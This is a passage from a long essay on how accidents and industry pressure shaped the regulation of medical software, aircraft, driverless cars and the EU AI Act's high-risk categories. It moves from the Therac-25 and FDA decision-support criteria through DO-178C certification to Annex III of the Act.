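The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off when something was wrong. AECL left out some of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same editing fault in his Therac-20. It had been blowing fuses whenever a new class of students learned to use the machine, but the protective circuits stopped it from hurting anyone. Years of safe use were therefore weak evidence that the software was safe. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 had excluded programming errors and put the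 chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

### What the FDA changed after the accidents

The FDA learned of the Tyler overdoses from the Texas health department. On 2 May 1986 it declared the machine defective under the 1968 radiation law, which let it demand a repair plan and approve or reject it. The radiation law was thus useful for a software problem. The agency's powers under device law were weak, and according to Computing Cases it could recommend a recall but not force one.

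AECL's first letter to clinics advised them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape down the switch. The FDA complained that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. It rejected several drafts of the repair plan and asked for test plans and software documents that AECL had never written. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA recommended that clinics stop routine treatment, and it insisted on hardware locks because it no longer trusted software alone to keep the machine safe. Clinics could resume normal use in August 1987, after AECL agreed to more than twenty changes.

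The wider changes are harder to attribute to the Therac-25. In 1985 manufacturers had to report injuries from devices, but hospitals did not. Congress extended this requirement to hospitals in 1990, after its auditors estimated that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. The Therac-25 was a good example of this underreporting, but the auditors were writing about all devices.

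Leveson and Turner report that the FDA also extended its procedures to cover software after the Therac-25 accidents. In 1991 it issued guidance for staff reviewing computer-controlled devices on the 510(k) route, according to the notice for the FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996). The same year it drafted a guideline on manufacturing computerised devices, which would cover CT and MRI scanners, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA issues software guidance* (1991). The FDA's 1997 rule on quality systems was based partly on a study of software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991, which attributed over 90% of the failures to design errors, according to the law firm Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021). The Therac-25 was the worst case in the period and probably contributed to these changes, but an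 FDA task force had been studying software in medical devices as early as 1983, before the first overdose.

The FDA kept clearing devices based on their similarity to earlier ones, although the Therac-25 had shown how badly this method can work for software. Most medical AI still reaches the US market this way. Kim (2026) argues that the theory of equivalence is incompatible with machine learning and that the FDA should stop forcing medical AI into the device system. The Therac-25 supports part of this argument by showing that two programs can look alike and share code, yet one can be lethal because of the equipment around it.

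### Competent human intervention

In September 1987, two months after AECL submitted its final repair plan, the FDA's device centre issued a draft policy on computer products. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) lists the products that the policy exempted from the requirement to notify the agency before sale: general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, software for teaching and non-clinical research, and software that left room for "competent human intervention". The last exemption covered systems whose output a person with clinical judgement could check "before any impact on human health occurs" (FDA wording quoted in *Genetic database software as medical devices*). A 1989 draft repeated the policy, and the FDA worked from it for almost twenty years without making it final.

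The idea that the Therac-25 inspired the phrase is unsupported, although the dates suggest it might have. The policy mainly identified software the FDA would leave alone, which would be an odd response to six overdoses. The Therac-25's program was also part of a machine the FDA already regulated, while the exemption covered products such as programs that advise doctors. Leveson and Turner describe the FDA's response to the overdoses at length without connecting it to the exemption.

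The accidents partly fit the logic of the policy. A patient could receive a fatal dose in under a second, too fast for an operator to step in, so software of that kind would not have qualified for the exemption. But the accidents also reveal a weakness in the policy, because operators at Hamilton and Tyler did intervene. They pressed the key to proceed because the display showed that the patient had received little or no dose. Leveson and Turner conclude that operators cannot be expected to verify a machine's work without some means of detecting its errors. A rule drawn from the Therac-25 would have depended on what the operator could see, as well as whether one was present.

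The phrase survived because groups outside the FDA wanted to keep it. In 1996 the agency invited discussion about regulating clinical software, and in May 1997 *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record* warned hospitals that their record and billing programs might become illegal. *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997) set out the response of a consortium that included the American Medical Informatics Association, medical librarians and nurses. The consortium wanted the FDA to concentrate on the riskiest systems, those in which a competent person has little chance to intervene, and to exempt most others. Hospitals would oversee their own software through local committees.

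In 2013 the FDA and foreign regulators agreed on a definition of stand-alone software as a medical device. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) reports that the software industry feared a broad programme of regulation and pressed Congress to clarify the law. Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed five kinds of software from the FDA's control. Four were fairly uncontroversial, such as billing systems and fitness apps. The fifth was clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. Its exemption clearly continues the idea from 1987 that a doctor who can check a program's advice protects the patient. Injuries seem to have played no part in either the 1997 or the 2016 step.

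### The four criteria and two products

Decision support software escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria, which Covington (2026), a law firm, sets out:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that records such signals.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or in general.
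3. The maker intends it to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a particular patient.

Suppose a program marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist. The radiologist looks at the same image and can dismiss any mark, so the program arguably meets the fourth criterion. But it fails the first, and that alone means the maker needs the FDA's permission before selling it.

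Suppose a doctor gives a text-based assistant a patient's age, smoking history and symptoms, and the radiologist's written report of a small lung nodule. The assistant recommends another scan in six months and shows the guideline it used. Because it analyses no images, uses medical information, advises a professional and shows its reasons, its maker can sell it without asking the FDA. If the assistant misreads the report and the patient needs an immediate biopsy, the cancer will keep growing, just as it would if image-reading software had missed it.

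Small changes would bring the assistant under the FDA's control. It would fail the first criterion if it opened the scan itself, the third if it advised the patient directly, and the fourth, as the FDA reads it, if the doctor had to act on its advice immediately. The first criterion depends on what goes into the program, not on how many patients the program affects, how often it is wrong, or how easily a doctor could notice the errors.

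The fourth criterion comes closer to measuring risk, but enforcing it is much harder than checking whether a program takes in an image. Evans and Ossorio point out that the law requires only that the maker intend the software to explain itself to doctors, even if it fails to. They think the FDA could reject a maker's claim if users could not possibly follow the program's reasoning, but in 2018 the agency had no standard for judging this. They also warn that doctors may rely on exempt software anyway and then bear the liability for any injury.

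### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. Commissioner Marty Makary said the new version cut unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington found that it kept most of the agency's earlier approach. Any program that analyses medical images still fails the first criterion, so it is still regulated as a medical device.

The main change helps text-based tools. In 2022 the FDA read the third criterion as requiring software to offer a doctor several options, because the statute says "recommendations" in the plural. A program that named one treatment was a device even if only one treatment made sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is appropriate, but it does not explain how a developer should decide that. It has also kept its reading of the statute, so a later FDA could reverse the change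 without going to Congress.

The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. It gives the example of a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test result. Bill Lotter told Carey that the FDA would previously have regulated such a program. The blood test comes from a laboratory device, but the program uses the reported result and does not analyse the device's signal. Software that uses a finished number or written finding can thus avoid review that would be required if it analysed the raw data.

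The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, though it moved that restriction from the third criterion to the fourth. It justifies the restriction on the grounds of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's commentary, the only evidence the FDA cites is a 2004 article from an aeronautics journal. That article is thin support for a rule about doctors using language models.

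Covington notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI, although the FDA had announced it as focused on AI, and does not cover tools for patients, such as symptom checkers and health chatbots. Earlier drafts had proposed to leave some patient tools alone, but the FDA dropped that policy in 2022 and did not restore it. The clearest line between reviewed and unreviewed health AI therefore applies to tools for professionals, while oversight of patient tools depends on older policies and on what their makers say the products are for.

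### What 1,094 out of 1,430 shows

Between September 1995 and December 2025, the FDA authorised 1,430 medical devices with an AI component, of which 1,094 (76.5%) were in radiology and 1,376 (96.2%) went through the 510(k) route. Lee and Youn (2026) counted them from the FDA's public list in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. A second study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, reached the same totals. It found no device under a psychiatry panel, partly because the FDA classifies behavioural therapy software for psychiatric disorders under its neurology rules.

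The list contains only products that the FDA has authorised, so these figures do not show that radiology has most of the medical AI, or most of its risk. A company needs authorisation before it can sell an image reader, but a text assistant that meets the four criteria never appears on the list, however many hospitals use it. Lee and Youn also counted new versions of a device separately when each had its own authorisation, and they caution that authorisation does not mean adoption.

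The 1,094 also reflects how familiar the review process is in radiology, as well as its burden. A company that makes an image reader knows which office to approach, what evidence to bring and which earlier product to compare its own with. Each clearance adds another product that later applicants can cite, so radiology's lead makes the next radiology product easier to clear. In a field with no suitable earlier product, the first company must take a different route, called De Novo, and show from scratch that its device is safe and effective. Only 37 devices on the list took this route. Some firms still find the burden in radiology too high, and one has petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology AI.

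The companies' interests reinforce this. Large established manufacturers obtained 93% of their AI authorisations in radiology, compared with 72% for start-ups. Many of the large firms sell scanners, and Lee and Youn suggest that they use AI to make them more attractive.

The change over time is some evidence that technology mattered more than the legal category:

| Years | AI devices authorised | Share in radiology |
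|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 35.7% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 62.1% |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 85.5% |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 77.5% |

The FDA regulated image-reading software throughout. It approved the first such program, for mammograms, in 1998 by its strictest procedure, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*. Radiology's share rose when deep learning, a method that works especially well on images, became practical, but it should have been high from the start if legal treatment alone had drawn companies into the field. Radiologists had stored images in a standard digital format since the 1980s and 1990s, so they had large collections to train on. However, the Cures Act removed some text software from FDA oversight in December 2016, just as the new image-reading software arrived. Both events would have raised radiology's share, and their effects cannot be separated using the counts.

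### How much the injuries explain

The first criterion covers any medical image, including an ultrasound scan or a photograph of a skin lesion, and signals such as heart tracings. If fear of radiation had shaped it, one would expect it to single out X-rays. Lee and Youn could identify the type of imaging for 629 radiology devices, and 233 of them (37%) worked with ultrasound or MRI, which do not use the ionising radiation that injured Dally and the Therac-25 patients.

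Other countries' rules support the same conclusion. Europe also had radiation accidents, including some at Hammersmith and Hamburg in the 1960s, but its device rules do not separate software that analyses images from software that does not. They classify software by how serious the result of a wrong decision could be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, so a text program that informs a diagnosis normally needs a certificate too. Australia did draw a line at images in 2021, when it exempted some decision support software that does not directly analyse images or signals from another device (*Where Does Responsibility Lie?* gives the terms). Congress had written such a line into law five years earlier, and copying seems a likelier explanation than a separate memory of radiation injuries.

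Convenience explains more, because anyone can tell whether a program takes in an image, whereas deciding whether a doctor can follow its reasoning takes judgement. Developers can also test image programs more easily, by running them on thousands of scans whose correct answers are known. Text assistants have no comparable set of inputs. These advantages help explain why the line has lasted and why so many products on the regulated side of it have passed through the FDA. It is less certain that they were Congress's reasons in 2016. Evans and Ossorio's account suggests that the industry wanted relief for software whose status was in doubt, and that Congress left image software where it was because its status was clear.

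Software that read scans counted as a medical device because the 1976 law covers products that diagnose disease, and because the FDA long regulated an accessory together with the device it served, so the software could be treated as an extension of the scanner. This is the one place where the radiation injuries probably still have some influence, since they helped make imaging machines a closely supervised product with expert reviewers. But injuries from pacemakers and contraceptives did more than those from X-rays to create the clearance requirement. Software companies had more influence than any of these injuries over which programs were exempted.

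## Aviation: how crash investigations set the standard for AI in aircraft but not in cars

Aircraft rules have mostly grown in small steps, unlike drug law, which changed in two large steps, each soon after a disaster. After an aircraft accident, whether or not it makes headlines, investigators publish its probable cause, the regulator adds or tightens a requirement, and new designs have to meet it. A company that wants a neural network to control an airliner must therefore satisfy rules written in response to collisions, broken parts and confused pilots, although nobody has blamed an airliner crash on a neural network.

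### A law the industry wanted

Federal regulation of American aviation began without a disaster to prompt it. In the early 1920s, Americans needed no federal licence to build aircraft or fly passengers. Companies hoping to profit from air transport pressed the government for safety standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history of the country's first aviation regulator by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft today. Many people feared that the growing number of unregulated aircraft would cause chaos. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

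The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce as well as license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. The first regulations, issued on 31 December, required licences for aircraft, pilots and mechanics in interstate commerce. Anyone who missed the application deadline faced a $500 fine. The first type certificate, which approves a design, went to the Buhl Airster, an open three-seat biplane.

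The law's origin counts against the idea that strict oversight always begins with an injury. Flying had already killed many pilots, and fear of more deaths was part of the argument for the law, but no single crash led Congress to act. The people asking for rules expected to profit from them, because nervous customers would not buy tickets. The interest-group explanation fits better, though here the companies' interest largely matched the passengers'.

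The duty to investigate crashes created a permanent way for injuries to lead to new rules. Today the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot write rules, which leaves it free to criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA decides how to respond. It can amend the standards for future designs, and it can issue airworthiness directives, which order inspections, repairs or replacements on aircraft already flying. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report by Congress's research service, adds that airlines and repair stations must tell the FAA about serious malfunctions, so the FAA can issue a directive for a fault that has hurt nobody.

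### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The TWA crew had planned to fly at 19,000 feet and asked for 21,000 to avoid turbulence. Controllers refused because the United flight would be there. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, and the controllers agreed, which put the TWA flight at 21,000 feet anyway. It was now under visual flight rules, which made the pilots responsible for seeing other traffic.

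By about 10:13 a controller in Salt Lake City had reports showing both flights at the same altitude and due to cross the same line at 10:31. He did not warn either crew, and the rules did not require him to. The aircraft collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated crashes, concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time and that it could not determine why. Its report made no recommendations. The investigation therefore did not produce the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which moved responsibility for air safety from the Commerce Department to a new independent agency, the FAA.

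Planning for that agency had begun before the 1956 collision. A committee had proposed a modern system of air traffic control in 1948, but budget cuts and disputes between civil and military aviation slowed it down. A 1955 report to the government called the problem critical. President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan a solution in February 1956, four months before the collision, and in May 1957 Curtis recommended an independent agency. After two more collisions between civil and military aircraft in the spring of 1958, Eisenhower asked Congress for a law in June and signed it on 23 August. *Air Law*, a comment on the Act in the Michigan Law Review, says Congress recognized the need for immediate action only after several tragedies. *Thunder From the Canyon*, an article in the FAA's staff magazine, called the 1956 collision a trigger that had been cocked since the end of the Second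 World War.

As with drugs, a plan already existed when people died, and the deaths got it passed. The FAA counts eighty mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 to 1955. None involved two large airliners, and none led to a law of this kind. Even after the new agency was created, two airliners collided over New York in December 1960, killing 134 people. The FAA then limited how fast aircraft could fly near airports.

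### The 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners exposed weaknesses in how the FAA certifies aircraft. A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely, and a manufacturer can amend it for a new version instead of applying for a new one. Boeing received its first 737 certificate in 1967, and the FAA approved a dozen amendments over the next five decades without requiring a new certificate. The agency had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, as Congress had encouraged.

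The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how its nose pitched up and down. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when its angle to the oncoming air was too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots repeatedly countered the software, but it reset after five seconds and pushed the nose down again. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

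The FAA responded within weeks, but with the wrong remedy. It ordered airlines to adopt a procedure for pilots to follow if this happened and left the design alone, treating the problem as one that a trained crew could handle. On 10 March 2019 a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. China and the European Union grounded the MAX immediately. The FAA followed on 13 March and kept American MAX aircraft on the ground until November 2020.

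Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Many of its provisions answer particular findings about the MAX:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about software that an aircraft needs in order to handle acceptably, and face fines of up to $1 million for each failure to disclose safety-critical information.
- They must support their assumptions about how fast pilots react with test data or other technical evidence.
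- The FAA must approve each employee who does certification work on its behalf, and managers may not pressure those employees.

The Act also repealed parts of a 2018 law, passed weeks before the Lion Air crash, that had directed the FAA to certify aircraft faster by delegating more. Unlike in 1958, investigators' findings shaped the Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-579* credits reviews by the NTSB, an international panel of regulators and others with informing an earlier version of the reform.

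The FAA took years to carry it out. In November 2023 the agency issued a policy that made manufacturers disclose detailed data on flight controls, according to American Machinist's *FAA Implementing New Jet Certification Standards* (2023). The following August it issued a broader rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and guidance based partly on advice a working group gave in 2010, eight years before the Lion Air crash.

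### One failure in a billion flight hours

The FAA's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failures by severity. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA has attached numbers to these terms since 1982, and the limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

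The number comes from the accident record. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains that airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Engineers decided that new designs should do no worse, and assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures:

one in a million × 1/10 = one in 10 million per hour, for all system failures together

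one in 10 million ÷ 100 = one in a billion per hour, for each failure

Past crashes thus literally set the standard, but as a statistic rather than through the influence of any single crash. The standard comes closer to regulating present risk than the drug and device laws do, because it considers both how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. However, it treats an aircraft with two people aboard like one with 300, and at the same accident rate, an aircraft type that flies more hours will have more accidents.

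The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. MCAS depended on a single sensor, but it passed because Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted dive, so a false reading would not be catastrophic. The safety assessment was therefore only as reliable as the estimate of what a frightened crew would do in a few seconds.

### What DO-178C demands

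Nobody can test software for long enough to show that it fails no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Software also doesn't wear out like a metal part, and a programming error produces the same fault every time the same conditions arise. Aviation regulators therefore accept evidence about how a company built the software instead of a measured failure rate.

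The accepted way to provide that evidence is DO-178C, an industry standard. It sets its demands according to how bad a failure would be. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must:

1. write requirements for the software, derived from what the aircraft system has to do;
2. break these down until a programmer can code directly from them;
3. test the program against every requirement;
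4. record links in both directions, so that an auditor can follow any requirement to its code and tests, and any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it;
5. show that the tests exercised the whole structure of the code, including each condition in every decision.

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the nose is too high and the aircraft is in the air. The testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. They need one case in which both conditions hold and the alarm sounds, and two in which only one holds, a different one each time, and the alarm stays silent. If they find code that no requirement explains, they must remove it or justify it.

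*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under the standard. That record is impressive, but it excludes crashes in which the software did what its requirements specified, as MCAS did in the crashes that killed 346 people. Tracing code to requirements cannot reveal that a requirement is itself dangerous.

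### Why a neural network fits badly

Engineers train a neural network by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are mostly right. They don't write requirements for individual weights, so an auditor cannot trace requirements to the weights that determine the network's behaviour. The auditor can follow the code that multiplies the weights, but the same code could run a network that recognises runways or one trained for an unrelated task.

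Structural tests also lose their value for neural networks. Ordinary software takes different paths through its code for different inputs, and testers have to try them all. In many neural networks nearly all the code runs on every input, so a single photograph might satisfy a test meant to expose untried behaviour. Requirements are also very hard to write precisely, since "recognise the runway" has to specify what counts as a runway at dusk, in rain, with snow over half the markings.

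One alternative is mathematical proof. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, had certain safety properties. These networks are small, with 300 neurons each. Such proofs cover every input in a defined range, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases quickly. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. The method also requires access to the network's weights, which a supplier may refuse to give.

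Levy and Perl prefer a statistical approach, in which a regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of operating conditions. A tool called RoMA would then feed the network many slightly altered inputs and estimate how often it gives a wrong answer. On networks small enough to check exactly, RoMA's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

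This could work for many AI products, but one in a billion is a much harder target. To reach it with a manageable number of samples, RoMA has to fit a normal curve to the network's scores and extrapolate into the far tail, where a small error in the fit matters most. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal curve. The samples must also resemble the conditions the aircraft will meet, and crash investigators often find that the designers had not imagined the conditions that caused the crash.

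### Where European and American regulators stand

Regulators in Europe and the United States are trying to develop a way to certify machine learning alongside DO-178C. EUROCAE, a European standards body, set up a working group on certifying neural networks in coordination with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It has been drafting a standard with the American body SAE International, named ED-324 and ARP6983, that would cover data and training much as DO-178C covers requirements and code. The two bodies had not published it by November 2025, when EASA opened a consultation on its own specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Those specifications are general, and EASA planned a later proposal to apply them to particular parts of aviation. Levy and Perl (2026) still describe attempts to certify neural networks as early.

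The FAA has published an AI roadmap, which does not bind manufacturers. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the FAA's roadmap treats AI as a tool for which people remain accountable, while EASA's calls for AI that is understandable and allows humans to intervene. The FAA's roadmap also separates networks that engineers freeze before installation from those that keep learning in service, which are much harder to certify because the approved product would keep changing. In the meantime, the FAA can write special conditions for a single design when its standards do not fit, and Elias notes that it increasingly does this for software.

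A manufacturer can make its task easier by using the network where failure would not be catastrophic, or by pairing it with conventional software that takes over if the output looks unsafe. Both options keep the old standard in place and limit what the network may do.

AI faces less strict oversight elsewhere in aviation. Kierans and colleagues list uses such as crew management and messaging. An airline can buy crew-rostering software without asking the FAA to certify it as part of an aircraft, because the legal check comes later, when the rosters must comply with limits on pilots' working hours.

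### Why American carmakers certify themselves

Congress chose a different system for cars. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of selling cars they knew were dangerous. General Motors hired private investigators to investigate his private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September.

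The law was a response to road deaths, but a scandal over how a company had treated its critic got it passed. Crashes killed a few people at a time, and there was usually a driver to blame, so they resembled the scattered drug poisonings that had changed nothing before 1938.

The Act let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles and required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles met them. No official approves a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some models to test, and it can order a recall if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect.

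The US system for cars makes it hard to turn a crash into a requirement. The FAA can refuse to certify a new aircraft design that ignores a known danger, but NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. It must either write an objectively testable standard, which takes years, or pursue defects one at a time. European authorities do approve car models before sale, and since 2022 the EU has had an approval procedure for fully automated driving systems. The 1966 decision to let carmakers certify their own vehicles therefore explains why the US oversees cars less strictly than aircraft better than anything about cars themselves.

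### The Uber death and the Cruise injury

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB investigated, as it would have done after an air crash. It found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and so failed to predict her path. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the employee at the wheel had been looking at her phone.

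Up to this point, events had followed the same pattern as in aviation. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, but NHTSA left these assessments voluntary. Uber had suspended its testing within nine days of the death, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Prosecutors charged the employee but not the company.

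On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, for filing incomplete crash reports. That December General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

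Both companies suffered serious consequences, but neither injury led to a federal requirement for approval. California took the quickest official action against Cruise, whose permit it had issued and could revoke.

### The federal rules for driverless cars

Federal rules for driverless cars remain an extension of the 1966 system:

- The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover such things as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of them tests how well the software drives.
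- A vehicle that cannot meet a standard, for instance because it has no brake pedal, needs an exemption. In 2025 the law limited each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, and some members of Congress wanted to raise the limit.
- Companies must report certain crashes under an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and relaxed in June 2025.
- NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls, including of software.

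In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver, such as those on windscreen wipers. The changes would make driverless cars easier to sell without adding a test of their driving.

States decide who may operate on their roads. California's permit system requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. A company that wants to run driverless taxis there therefore faces strict oversight from the state.

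### Seventeen events in the history of driverless cars

Abraham and colleagues tested whether 17 major events changed the level of reported incidents with autonomous vehicles. They chose three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches of new services. For each event, they compared the average monthly level in the six months before with the average in the six months after. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, which measure how much the level normally varies from month to month.

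| Event | Date | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot | May 2016 | +0.84 |
| First federal policy on automated vehicles | September 2016 | −1.17 |
| Second federal policy | September 2017 | +1.97 |
| Fatal Uber crash | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Uber suspends testing | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Waymo begins driverless service in San Francisco | March 2022 | +0.37 |
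| Cruise pauses operations | October 2023 | +0.37 |

None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Of the eight events they expected to reduce incidents, only three were followed by a fall, and four were followed by a rise.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies react to a crash so quickly that the following six months include both the shock and the recovery. This may be true of Uber, but the study also had too little data to show much. It covered 75 incidents over 128 months, and 57% of those months had no incidents, so only a very large change could have stood out. Uber's crash and its suspension of testing fall in the same month, so they are one comparison counted twice.

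The study also provides little evidence about how incident rates changed, because most of its data are counts of incidents in the news. It includes mileage only for California from December 2020 to November 2024. In that period there were 39 reported incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles, with a slight downward trend that could be due to chance.

They also found almost no relationship between the news reports and the collisions that companies had to report to California (a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match). After Cruise stopped its cars, its collisions in the state's records fell to nearly zero, but the news-based count went up. Anyone relying on the news would have thought driverless cars were becoming more dangerous just after one of the largest fleets had left the road.

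## The EU AI Act: where its list of high-risk uses came from

Cars and aircraft get different oversight because legislators wrote separate laws for them, decades apart. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI in almost every field, so its drafters had to decide which uses deserved strict oversight. For AI in physical products, they mostly deferred to the older product laws listed in Annex I. For other uses, they wrote a new list, Annex III.

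Article 6 sets out two routes to high-risk status, and the requirements are largely the same for both. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists requirements that include managing risks, meeting quality criteria for data, documenting the system and keeping logs.

### Annex I: products that already needed an outside assessment

Annex I names about 20 EU product laws. AI is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions:

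1. It is a safety component of a product that one of these laws covers, or it is such a product itself.
2. The older law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

AI that decides when a lift's doors may open is high-risk under the AI Act because lifts already need an outside assessment. Similar AI in a product that the manufacturer may certify alone is not high-risk by this route, even if a failure would be just as dangerous. The Act relies on these existing requirements, not on a new assessment of the products.

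Some of the older decisions go back to injuries. German boiler owners set up the inspection associations now known as TÜV after a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, and much pressure equipment still needs an outside inspection. The EU was already revising its medical device rules when the French company PIP was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and the scandal helped make the 2017 law stricter. But the EU also passed product laws to make trade easier. The AI Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, list both the free movement of products and safety as objectives of those laws.

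The Act applies fully only to the first of Annex I's two sections. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists twelve product groups there, including machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Cars and civil aviation are in the second section. Only a few articles of the Act apply to AI in those products, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The EU's car and aviation regulators therefore keep control of their fields, and later changes to the rules they apply are meant to extend the Act's requirements to driverless cars and aircraft.

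### Annex III: eight areas and the evidence for them

Annex III covers uses that no product law dealt with in this way. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with its proposal for the Act, explains how officials chose them. They started with 132 examples of AI use collected by an international standards body, and added uses from the European Parliament, a public consultation and other sources. They then applied ten criteria, including how widely people used the system, how severe and reversible the harm could be, and whether the people affected could opt out.

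The second of the ten criteria was whether a system had already caused harm or raised significant concerns. The Commission reported a growing number of legal challenges but admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm was "scarce", because AI was new and nobody was monitoring it systematically.

The table lists the areas in the enacted *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, alongside evidence and arguments from the main account of the problem in the Commission's 2021 assessment. In a separate annex to that assessment, the Commission applied the criteria for high risk to individual uses.

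| Area | Examples of listed uses | Evidence or argument in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions | British judges had ruled a police force's facial recognition unlawful; a study found that gender-recognition software worked well for white men but not for black women |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply | Safety law did not cover AI in services such as infrastructure management |
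| Education | Admissions, grading, detecting cheating in exams | Discriminatory AI might violate the right to education |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring workers | Research had found that software showed adverts for high-paying jobs to men more than women |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls | A Dutch court had ruled against a welfare fraud system; a Finnish tribunal had banned a lender's scoring method |
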